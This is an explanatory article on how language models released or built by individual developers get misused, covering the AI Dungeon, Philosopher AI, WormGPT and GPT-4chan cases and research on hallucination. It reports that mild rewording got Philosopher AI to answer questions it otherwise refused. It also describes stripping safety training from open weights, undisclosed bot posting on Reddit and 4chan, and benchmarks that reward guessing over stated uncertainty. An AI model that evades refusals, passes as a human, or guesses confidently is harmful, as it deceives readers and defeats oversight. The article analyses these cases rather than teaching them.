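# Unanticipated misuse of language models released or built by individual developers

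## What counts as unanticipated misuse, and who are the developers?

Unanticipated misuse of a language model is harmful or unsuitable use by other people that the model's developer neither intended nor planned for. Suppose a hobbyist takes a small, freely downloadable language model, trains it a little further on a few thousand medicine leaflets so that it rewrites them in plain words, and puts it online for patients. Some weeks later, a seller of counterfeit tablets, whom the hobbyist has never heard of and probably never will, uses the model to write leaflets for the packets.

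Misuse of this kind can happen to any developer, including the largest companies. But a large company can pay people to look for abuse before a release and watch for it afterwards. Small developers are the individuals, volunteer groups and very small companies that train, modify, repackage or build on language models. They usually have to do both jobs themselves or leave them undone.

### Weights, hubs and hosted access

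A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and change the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. The hobbyist's starting model could already write English, so the hobbyist only had to train it on a lot of leaflets. Fine-tuning needs modest data and computing, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes as both a benefit and a risk because it lets more people adapt a model.

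Many models also go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so people who have the weights can alter it too. An unrestricted version is a modified copy of an open-weight model that no longer refuses most harmful requests. The counterfeiter didn't need one, because a request for a clear, friendly leaflet looks harmless whoever sends it. The model's ability to write such a leaflet is as useful to the seller as it is to patients, a property usually called dual use.

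People publish and download models on websites called model hubs. The best known is Hugging Face, run by the company of the same name. A model there usually comes with a model card, a page on which the developer describes the model, its intended use and where it fails. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the hub and found cards for only 67% of them. The median card was about 238 words long.

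A developer can also keep the weights and offer hosted access, where users send text to the developer's server and get text back. The developer can then keep logs, block certain requests, close an account, or repair the model for everybody at once. With downloadable weights, the model runs on the user's own machine and the developer cannot see how it is used. Solaiman and colleagues list advantages of this for the user, including privacy for sensitive material and certainty that the model will not suddenly change. They also list a drawback, that nobody can easily monitor a model running on someone else's computer. A developer probably cannot offer the privacy without this drawback, because the privacy that lets a doctor protect patients' letters also lets a forger hide his leaflets.

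Small developers have a financial incentive to publish weights on a hub instead of hosting a model, because a host pays for every user's computing, while people who download the weights pay for their own. Intermediate options include gated access, which requires people to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading the weights, and behavioural-use licences, which forbid named uses. Neither lets the developer see what happens after the download.

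### Four roles and what each one controls

The leaflet hobbyist modified someone else's model. Other small developers train their own models, repackage existing ones or build applications. How much of the later use they can influence varies greatly with their role.

Training a model from scratch gives a developer the most control. The developer chooses the training text, decides whether to add safety training, writes the model card and picks the licence. This is also the most expensive role, though volunteers can achieve a lot by pooling their efforts. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) describes BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights released in 2022, as the work of more than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries.

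Modifying an existing model is cheaper than training one from scratch. Besides fine-tuning a model, a developer can attach an adapter (a small add-on set of weights) or merge several models by combining their weights. The developer controls the new data and purpose but inherits everything else, often without being able to inspect it. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with openly available training data made up 79% of Hugging Face downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a set of leaflets may therefore know the leaflets well but have no idea what the original model was trained on.

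A repackager changes who can run a model but leaves its behaviour mostly unchanged. The main technique is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. This cuts the price of the graphics processors from at least $300,000 to at least $200,000, though few hobbyists can afford either. But quantisation also shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Quantisation may reduce accuracy, so people who use the smaller file are not using quite the same model that its maker tested.

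Longpre and colleagues found that three repackagers, organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more efficient formats, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These repackagers decide which models ordinary users can run, and they write the page those users see.

An application builder writes a website, chat program or game that passes the user's text to a model, usually with standing instructions about how to respond, and may never touch the model's weights. The company behind the text-adventure game AI Dungeon did this with OpenAI's models. If the application runs on the builder's own server, the builder can see how people use it, filter what goes in and out, and block individual users. If the model belongs to another company, that company can also set rules or withdraw the service. A good interface also brings in people who could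 not have run the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues note that these people without a technical background include both subject experts and malicious users.

Hugging Face calls such applications Spaces. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, counted 1,063,489 of them in February 2026 and found that only a small share of the hub's models had a recorded link to a Space. A model's developer may well be unaware of the applications that use it, since anyone can build one.

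A model can also pass through several developers, each building on the last one's release. Laufer and colleagues traced the descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146, spread over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from IBM's, 13 were quantised copies and 5 were fine-tunes, and two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Across the hub, the same researchers found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to child, so a user several generations down may see only some of the first developer's warnings, or none. The stranger who misuses a model may also be its next developer. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, reportedly started from a model that a volunteer research group had released.

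### How many work alone

Hugging Face records every upload or edit as a commit under the account that made it. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) used these commits to count the people behind each of more than 380,000 models, and found a mean of 1.18 and a median of 1. Osborne and colleagues did their own count of 348,181 models in October 2023. After removing bots and merging duplicate identities, they found that 87% of model repositories had a single contributor, and that 89% of roughly 100,000 developers had never contributed to the same model as anyone else.

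These counts may overstate how many developers work alone. A commit shows only whose account uploaded the files, so a company team that leaves all the uploading to one engineer looks like a single person. Both studies also cover image, speech and other models, not only language models. Still, a great many of the 87% would have to involve hidden teams for teamwork to be the norm on the hub.

The hub has since grown more than eightfold. By December 2026 it held over 3 million public models and 1.5 million Spaces, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. According to the same summary, about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, which complicates the picture of the lone hobbyist. A person is presumably behind most of these, but someone who delegates publishing may think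 even less about who will download the result.

Most released models are rarely downloaded. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer report, says that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. These popular repositories do not all belong to big companies. Longpre and colleagues found that models from unaffiliated individual users accounted for 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and these figures again cover every kind of model, not just language models. But some individual developers clearly reach a very large audience, and they can hardly know at release that they will.

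### What the developer meant, and what the developer expected

A model's intended use is what its developer built it to do. In the leaflet case, that is rewriting a leaflet the user pastes in. Out-of-scope use is any use the developer says the model is not meant or fit for. The hobbyist might sensibly rule out questions about doses asked without a leaflet.

This boundary exists only where someone has written it down. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no model card. Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that many repositories give incomplete or ambiguous descriptions of how people should use the model. Many uses of the hub's models are therefore neither in scope nor out of scope. Scope also doesn't determine whether a use is harmful. For example, a tenant who pastes in a rental contract is outside the intended use but may still get good help.

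Foreseeable misuse is harmful or unsuitable use that a reasonably informed person could have predicted before the release. Misuse that one developer did not anticipate is not necessarily unforeseeable, because other people might have predicted it. The hobbyist was thinking about patients and never considered the counterfeiter, so the misuse was unanticipated. It was still foreseeable, because a pharmacist asked who else might want a machine that writes convincing medicine leaflets could well have named a counterfeiter within minutes.

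Truly unforeseeable misuse is a much smaller class, because it would have to depend on something that no informed person could have known at the time, such as an ability that nobody had yet found in models of that type. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024), written by a group of lawyers and AI specialists, lists both "unforeseen and nefarious uses" and "emergent properties" among the reasons a contributor might want to change a licence after release. The first phrase covers anything the contributor failed to think of, so only the second comes close to describing what nobody could have thought of. The distinction matters because a developer can catch foreseeable misuse beforehand by asking the right person, but can only defend against the unforeseeable kind by being able to respond afterwards.

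Outsiders can't easily tell what a developer anticipated, because they have only the model card, the licence and whatever the developer says once the harm is public, when the developer has a reason to claim that nobody could have known. The answer also depends on how specifically the misuse is described. A developer who copies a line forbidding all illegal use has, in a sense, anticipated every crime. A more useful test is whether the developer expected the misuse in enough detail to do something about it. "Someone may use this for fraud" is too vague to pass, but "someone may print these leaflets and put them in packets of fake medicine" is specific enough, because the developer could, for instance, have the model add a line to every leaflet telling the reader to check with a pharmacist. The test does not cover marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already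 do with other tools.

### Deliberate abuse and honest reliance

Misuse can also be unintentional. A parent might ask the same model how much medicine to give a feverish child and get a fluent, wrong answer. Unlike the counterfeiter, she means no harm, but she has used the model for something it cannot do reliably, and the result may be worse than anything he causes. "Misuse" is an awkward word for her case because it seems to blame her. If the hobbyist never wrote down that the model should not answer such questions, a fair part of the fault is the hobbyist's.

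Gagnon and colleagues describe an invented case that contains both patterns, although the model in it analyses body movement, not language. A contributor releases the model to help prevent accidents at work, partly by studying how people walk. Some users repurpose it for mass surveillance. Others use it to decide which workers need a break, and may believe they are doing just what the contributor hoped for, but the model turns out to put women at a significant disadvantage.

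Deliberate abuse and good-faith reliance call for different responses. A prominent warning might well have stopped the parent, but it would not have stopped the counterfeiter and might have given him ideas. Better accuracy on doses would protect the parent but also make the counterfeiter's leaflets more convincing. Carelessness falls between the two patterns. For example, a clinic that puts the model on its website without reading the model card is negligent, though its patients are not. Both patterns can also occur in one event, as when the counterfeiter abuses the model on purpose and the person who opens the packet relies on the leaflet in good faith, without knowing that a model wrote it.

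## How have people misused models and apps made by small developers?

Four cases from 2019 to 2023 are well documented publicly. Text generators were new enough then that journalists reported almost any strange use of them. In two cases, the developer built an app on an OpenAI model. In the other two, the developer started, or said he started, from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

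### AI Dungeon, 2019 to 2021

Nick Walton wrote AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019, while he was an undergraduate at Brigham Young University. He had been playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a program to act as the dungeon master, who narrates the story and decides what happens when a player tries something odd. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, the first version drew a few thousand players and wrote largely incoherent stories. In November OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, the model behind the game. Walton fine-tuned it on interactive stories copied from a gamebook website, let players type whatever they liked, and put the result online in December.

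A hundred thousand people played the game in the first week. Each new session moved five gigabytes of model data between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents, and the university lab paying for it ran up a $50,000 bill in three days. Walton took the game offline and founded a company, Latitude, with his brother Alan to run a commercial version. By February 2020, the game had passed a million players.

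Sexual content appeared almost immediately. Some players sought it, but others got it without asking, including people who had only tried to mount a dragon to travel. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that Walton acknowledged the problem on Reddit within days of the launch, and that in the game's early months players were already posting that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that screened the model's suggestions for certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotica because the model used euphemisms instead.

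Walton later said that the pornography was "not something we expected" (Utah Business, *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*). He explained that the programmer of an ordinary game starts with nothing and has to write every possibility, whereas with a language model everything is possible at the start and the developer has to work out how to add limits.

In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

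Accounts differ on who found the stories about children. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had revealed them in April 2021 and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude was looking at published stories and OpenAI at the text passing through its servers.

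OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid this material, a change Latitude says it agreed with. OpenAI let Latitude choose between writing its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's filters, which also blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. Latitude had 20 employees and no other supplier of language models, and it thought it might lose access to OpenAI's models altogether. It wrote its own filter and switched it on in late April without telling the players.

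The filter blocked harmless text, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player described a story in which the main character, a mother, could no longer hug her children goodbye before leaving for work. Other players posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should have blocked but didn't. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist. A list of forbidden words is a poor way to tell whether an age refers to a child or an object.

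Players were even angrier about privacy. Latitude's staff reviewed flagged stories, including private ones, and might read a player's other stories if a flag looked correct. Many people had used the game to write things they wouldn't have shown anyone. One man told Vice that he was exploring fantasies his wife did not share. Another player was using the game to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child. Someone in that position has an unusually good reason to write about the forbidden subject in private, but was probably more likely than most players to have their stories read by staff.

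The stories leaked in two other ways. In April somebody used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures, then analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%. This figure covers all sexual content, and there is no comparable count of stories involving minors. Latitude fixed the flaw promptly but concedes in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* that it took too long to tell its players. In May about 100 excerpts from players' private stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor working for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier, whose job was to help OpenAI detect sexual text about children. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge.

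Latitude had also been banning players automatically, some of them wrongly. Community members then discovered unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude later found that OpenAI's underlying model contained more. The game had therefore been producing some of the forbidden scenes by itself, and the company had punished some players for text they had not written. Latitude apologised, removed the material from its own data and trained a new model.

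After the episode, the rating of Latitude's game in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. More than 6,000 people joined the chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, within days, before it had released a test version. NovelAI used an open-weight model, so OpenAI's rules did not apply to it. In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would now send it to a slower model of its own instead of blocking the player. Latitude later changed its main supplier.

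AI Dungeon now leaves private stories unmoderated and limits the model instead, according to its page *How does content moderation work?* The software generates several continuations, discards any that fail the filter and shows the player one that passes. If none passes, the player sees a message but isn't penalised. This policy would have spared the mother in the story a lot of trouble, but it still depends on the filter recognising the right things.

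### Philosopher AI, 2020

Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver, built Philosopher AI partly to learn how to keep a language model under control. The app passed users' questions to GPT-3 and returned a few paragraphs of musing. In *Philosopher AI*, Ayfer described the app as an experiment in creating a fairly consistent persona that "tries to avoid inappropriate content". When a reporter tried it for The Next Web's *This Philosopher AI has its own existential questions to answer* (2020), it refused most sensitive questions but sometimes answered them when they were slightly reworded.

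In autumn 2020, a bot account named thegentlemetre spent over a week replying to questions on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members, about once a minute. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020), it also posted on a science forum.

Many of the bot's replies were harmless, and the most popular was a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories, including one that the Illuminati had controlled humanity since the beginning of time. When a user asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot posted a warm reply thanking its parents, teachers and friends for their support. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) found that this reply had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt answers, from people who had no particular reason to suspect that a bot had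 written it.

The bot first drew suspicion when a Reddit user asked how anyone could write so many long, deep posts so quickly. Philip Winston, a software engineer, read some of them, suspected GPT-3 and said so on a forum about the model, where another user noticed that the posts resembled the output of Philosopher AI. Gizmodo reported that the bot's replies tended to be six paragraphs long, which was the most that Philosopher AI would write at a time. Ayfer presumably set that limit to save money or to keep the answers readable, but it also made his app's output recognisable.

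The same user alerted Ayfer, who confirmed that the posts came from his app. He said its bot detection seemed to be broken and immediately began fixing it. He later told Gizmodo that the person responsible had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to get past its captcha, a test that separates people from programs. The long posts stopped. A couple of days later the account posted two single-sentence replies, apparently typed by hand. None of these reports identifies who was behind the account.

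All this seems to have caused Ayfer little trouble beyond an urgent repair. He ran the app's only route to the model, so he could close it for everyone at once, but he could do nothing about the hundreds of posts already on Reddit.

Ayfer's content filter would not have helped much even if it had worked perfectly, because a kind reply about depression is what a well-behaved persona should produce. The deception depended on where the text went and who readers thought had written it, and the app had no information about either. Ayfer told Gizmodo that every AI product needed excellent testing and abuse prevention, which is true but a lot to expect of one person with an experimental app.

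### WormGPT, 2023

WormGPT was a chatbot for criminals. Its seller, who used the name Last, advertised it on a hacking forum as an alternative to ChatGPT that would do "all sorts of illegal stuff", and charged €500 to €5,000 for a licence. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext asked it to write an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result unsettlingly persuasive.

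Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, followed the seller's old usernames to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. He said that he had done about a third of the work and that roughly 200 customers had paid. He also said that the service had run on GPT-J since its launch, but he would not discuss where its models came from, so the link to GPT-J rests on his word. He said he wasn't doing it for money, though 200 licences at the advertised prices would have brought in between €100,000 and €1 million.

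By August, Morais was describing WormGPT as a project that had attracted the wrong users, and he wanted people to think of it as uncensored rather than criminal. Customers had tried to use it for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and phishing (tricking people with fake messages). He said he had since blocked several subjects, including murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse, ransomware and financial crime. The service could still write fake-invoice emails, but he was working on that and said most of them now came out incomplete.

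Some of this may be true. Morais had good reason to block the subject of kidnapping when his name was about to appear in the press, and a crude block is easy to add. But Krebs reports no test of the blocks, and it is very hard to believe that the crimes surprised Morais, because he had invited them in his original advert. At the launch he also published a disclaimer saying that the sellers were not responsible if customers used the tool for "bad stuff", which suggests he expected such use. A year earlier he had been selling a program that stole data and recorded keystrokes.

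In late July, when WormGPT's seller was supposedly tightening the rules, he assured a forum member that malicious code from it would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs, which casts further doubt on his account. His list of blocked subjects included ransomware but not malicious software in general. The original advert has since disappeared, and new ones described the service as private and without limits. He was most likely changing how the product looked to outsiders while still selling it to much the same people.

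If Morais was telling the truth about GPT-J, he used the work of small developers, EleutherAI's volunteers, for crime. Because they had published the model's weights, they could neither see what he was doing nor stop him.

### GPT-4chan, 2022

A year before WormGPT, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had also adapted GPT-J, and did so openly. He fine-tuned it on an existing collection of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories are routine. The collection held 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. Kilcher called the result the most horrible model on the internet.

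Kilcher's aims seem to have been mixed. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient (2022), looked through the public discussion on Kilcher's chat server and found that the project took about three months and began with a plan for a research paper on whether people on the board could tell the model from a person. Kilcher dropped the plan at some point and later called the project a prank.

He then connected the model to bots and let them post on the board without disclosing that they were bots. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, which is roughly ten a minute and about a tenth of everything on the board.

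Users soon noticed, and started threads to work out whether they were dealing with a bot, a government agent or a whole team. They were suspicious because there were so many posts and because many of them were empty. The model had learned to leave the text blank from people who posted pictures without words, but the bots couldn't post pictures. After Kilcher switched the bots off, users of the board kept accusing one another of being bots.

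On 3 June 2022, Kilcher released a video about the project and put the model's weights on Hugging Face, but he did not publish the code for the bots. His model card warned that the model was very likely to produce hateful text and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. Vee (2022) observes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce more hateful text.

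Critics made separate objections to the posting and to the release. KCramer opened the discussion *Decision to Post* on the model's page, accepting that somebody might train and test such a model but asking why Kilcher had let it write 30,000 posts unfiltered. Liang and Reich (2022) made a similar argument in a public statement that had 360 signatories by early July. They granted that there could be reasonable grounds for training a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but found none for the way Kilcher had used his.

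Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, opposed the release. She argued that no ethics board would have approved the posting experiment, because it exposed people, many of them probably teenagers, to harmful material without their consent. Because the experiment had already shown what the model could be used for, she said, anyone who wanted it should have to register, describe their research and sign an agreement, as researchers do for sensitive medical data.

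Kilcher replied by challenging her to name one concrete harm that people could cause with the model but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words.

Kilcher was asking for evidence that the release had already hurt somebody and that no other tool would have done the same harm. The question about other tools is a fair one about marginal risk, because GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public, and a competent programmer could have made much the same model. Asking for evidence of harm is much less fair, because the weights had been available for only a few days, and people who receive automated abuse usually can't tell which model wrote it. One critic compared Kilcher to a man who pollutes the air and demands to see the specific case of lung cancer he caused.

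Kurenkov answered that the release saved other people work, because Kilcher had already trained the model and published code for running it on a server. Kilcher accepted that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant. Nobody had measured the effect, and neither Kurenkov nor Mellor reports a case in which somebody else used a downloaded copy to harass people. The critics were therefore arguing from the likelihood of harm, which is a good basis for caution before a release but could not meet Kilcher's demand.

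Hugging Face at first left the model up but disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the page. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, explained that Kilcher had given clear warnings and that researchers might learn something from the model, which had also scored surprisingly well on a test of truthfulness. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Users answered that the real danger was somebody downloading the weights and generating thousands of messages, rather than one visitor generating a single message on a web page.

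On 7 June the company hurriedly released a first version of gated access and applied it to the model. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads entirely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

Kilcher deserves some credit for contacting Hugging Face before the release, when gating was not yet ready. One of its employees later said that the company should probably have asked him to wait. But he did not need the company's help to restrict access. He kept the records of the bots' conversations private and invited researchers to contact him for them, and he could have done the same with the weights.

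The main consequence for him was a worse reputation among other researchers. The video became one of his most popular, though he earned no advertising money from it. Oakden-Rayner received many transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising him, and he condemned those messages.

### Which misuse did the developers see coming?

AI Dungeon comes closest to misuse that the developer did not anticipate, but only at first. Walton wanted the game to act as a dungeon master, and he probably wasn't thinking about sexual scenes with children when he put it online. Anyone who had read much amateur fiction on the web could have warned him, and his own players did within months. The filter came about sixteen months after the launch. For most of that time Latitude knew enough about the problem to act, but it took only limited steps until OpenAI insisted.

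By 2025, anyone running a role-play chatbot should have expected this sort of trouble. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025) reports that the security firm UpGuard spent 24 hours collecting text from misconfigured role-play chatbots, which were leaking users' prompts onto the open web in near real time. Several prompts described the sexual abuse of children, some as young as seven. The operators may not have been small developers, but Latitude faced the same combination of abusive requests and exposed private fantasies in April 2021.

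Ayfer had built defences against bots, so he clearly anticipated them, but he didn't expect somebody to reverse-engineer his iPhone app to get around those defences. The person's use of the app was also foreseeable, since OpenAI had named impersonating others online as one of its reasons for holding back the full GPT-2 in 2019.

In the other two cases, the developer was himself a misuser. Morais sold a tool for crime to people who wanted to commit crimes. The only misuse that could have been unanticipated was his own misuse of GPT-J, which the volunteers who made the model might not have expected. Even they could have foreseen it in general terms, because a model that can write fluent English can also write scams.

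Kilcher's case is less simple, because his critics didn't point to any law he had broken and his model card was honest. But the notice that Hugging Face later put on the model's page defines misuse as deliberately generating harmful content, such as hate speech, on websites that prohibit bots. By that definition, he was probably the first person to misuse his own model. His warning on the card shows that he also anticipated others might misuse it, but he released it anyway.

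An informed person could have predicted the misuse in all four cases. The cases differ more in what the developer could do afterwards. Ayfer stopped the abuse with one fix. Latitude could also change what its users were able to do, but doing so reduced their privacy. Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan after more than 1,400 downloads, while EleutherAI had no way to block access.

All four cases also became public because the misuse was easy to notice. One bot posted every minute, ten others wrote a tenth of the posts on a message board, Morais advertised, and AI Dungeon's players sent their stories through a server that OpenAI monitored. A person who downloaded the same GPT-J weights and used them to write three threatening letters a week would have done none of these things, and neither EleutherAI nor anyone else would be likely to connect the letters with the model.

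## What goes wrong when people rely on these models for facts?

A parent who asks the leaflet model how much medicine to give a feverish child will probably get a confident-sounding answer with a specific dose. The dose may well be right, but she can't tell from the answer, because the model writes wrong doses as fluently as right ones.

### Why a text predictor states falsehoods

A language model gets a lot of practice at grammar and tone during its main training, when it learns to predict text, because both follow patterns that many facts lack. Thousands of biographies can teach a model that a date comes after the words "was born on", but one person's birthday may appear in a single document, and nothing else in the text would let the model work it out. The model still writes a date, because a date is the most likely thing to come next.

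In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion weights, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

They also proved a minimum error rate. Suppose somebody uses a model to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then:

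error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is usually small after the main training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its main training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors but would predict text very poorly.

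Later training teaches models to express uncertainty to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that expresses its uncertainty. A small developer who picks a starting model from the top of a leaderboard may therefore be choosing one that scores well partly by guessing.

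Fine-tuning the model on the missing facts can cause new errors. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts more slowly than facts that fit what they have already learned, and that the new facts, once learned, may increase false statements about the old ones. If the hobbyist trained the model to recite doses from a few thousand leaflets, it might give more accurate doses for those medicines and less accurate doses for all the others.

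### How many facts a small model holds

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, based on training hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. If the figure holds for somewhat larger models, GPT-J's six billion weights could store about 2.7 gigabytes. Its training collection is 825 gigabytes, according to the model's Hugging Face page, which is far too much to fit even after compression.

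*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) shows which facts language models lose. Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service then looked for each reference in scholarly catalogues and compared the title, authors, year and other details.

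The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, produced 215 references, of which the service could verify only 22. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Larger versions of Llama did better. With 8 billion weights, 30% of references were fully verified and 42% were entirely unverified. With 70 billion, 63% were fully verified and 18% entirely unverified, and with 405 billion, 72% and 13%. The rest were mostly real works with some detail wrong, and these errors are probably the hardest for a reader to notice.

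Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of 16 of the models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Quality combines the accuracy and relevance of the references. For a model with 8 billion weights, the formula predicts a quality of about 0.26 on climate change and only 0.04 on rural school dropout. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality, so individual models can differ a good deal from its predictions. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, did much worse on rural school dropout (0.43) than on climate change (0.90).

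The test was rather harsh because the instructions required ten references and forbade any commentary, so a model had little chance to say it was unsure. Smith also co-founded the checking service, although his four co-authors validated it without counting his ratings. They found that it never accepted an invented reference but sometimes failed to confirm real ones, which would make the models look slightly worse than they are. Scholarly references may also differ from other facts. Still, a question about paracetamol is probably more like one about climate change, and a question about a brand sold in one small country is more like one about rural school dropout.

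Newer small models still have this problem, although they write and reason about as well as much larger models did a few years ago. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Many of the answers, such as the year a museum opened, could not be worked out by reasoning. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy correlated strongly with size. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by only about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and a tenth of what the general progress of small models would predict.

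Li's method somewhat exaggerates the link with model size, because he dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This filter affects the comparison between old and new models less. If that comparison is right, newer small models sound better informed than older ones but hold little more factual knowledge, so users who judge a model by its prose will trust the newer ones too much.

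The hobbyist's intended use largely avoids the problem. When a patient pastes in a leaflet, the model only has to copy the dose from it correctly. The parent's question, though it looks like a smaller request, requires the model to supply the dose from its weights.

### What the cards warn and what people build

Developers have warned for years against relying on these models for facts. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the card for the smallest GPT-2 model, quotes OpenAI's statement that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and that OpenAI therefore does not support uses that require true text. Hugging Face counted about 10.1 million downloads of this model in one month in mid-2026. Automated software tests may account for many of these, and plenty of uses don't require true text.

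The GPT-J card on Hugging Face is blunter: "Never depend upon GPT-J to produce factually accurate output." It explains that the likeliest next piece of text is often not the most accurate. It also rules out using the model as it stands for direct interaction with people, and recommends that a person check the output before release. The same page lists 100 Spaces that use GPT-J. Some may be story generators or demonstrations, for which accuracy hardly matters, but Spaces are made for people to interact with.

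Fact-checking is a demanding use, and small organisations have good reason to want open models for it. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) point out that non-profits and watchdog groups often can't afford large systems. The team therefore tested open models with at most 70 billion weights on 1,050 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The set had 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023. It also had 500 claims from 2024, only 30 of them true, to test how the models handled events after their training.

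The models were good at telling whether an article dealt with a given claim. They also judged claims well when given the professional fact-check, though someone who already has the fact-check has little need for the model. They did worse when they had to check claims on their own, and had particular trouble confirming true ones. On this task, they were less accurate than RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job.

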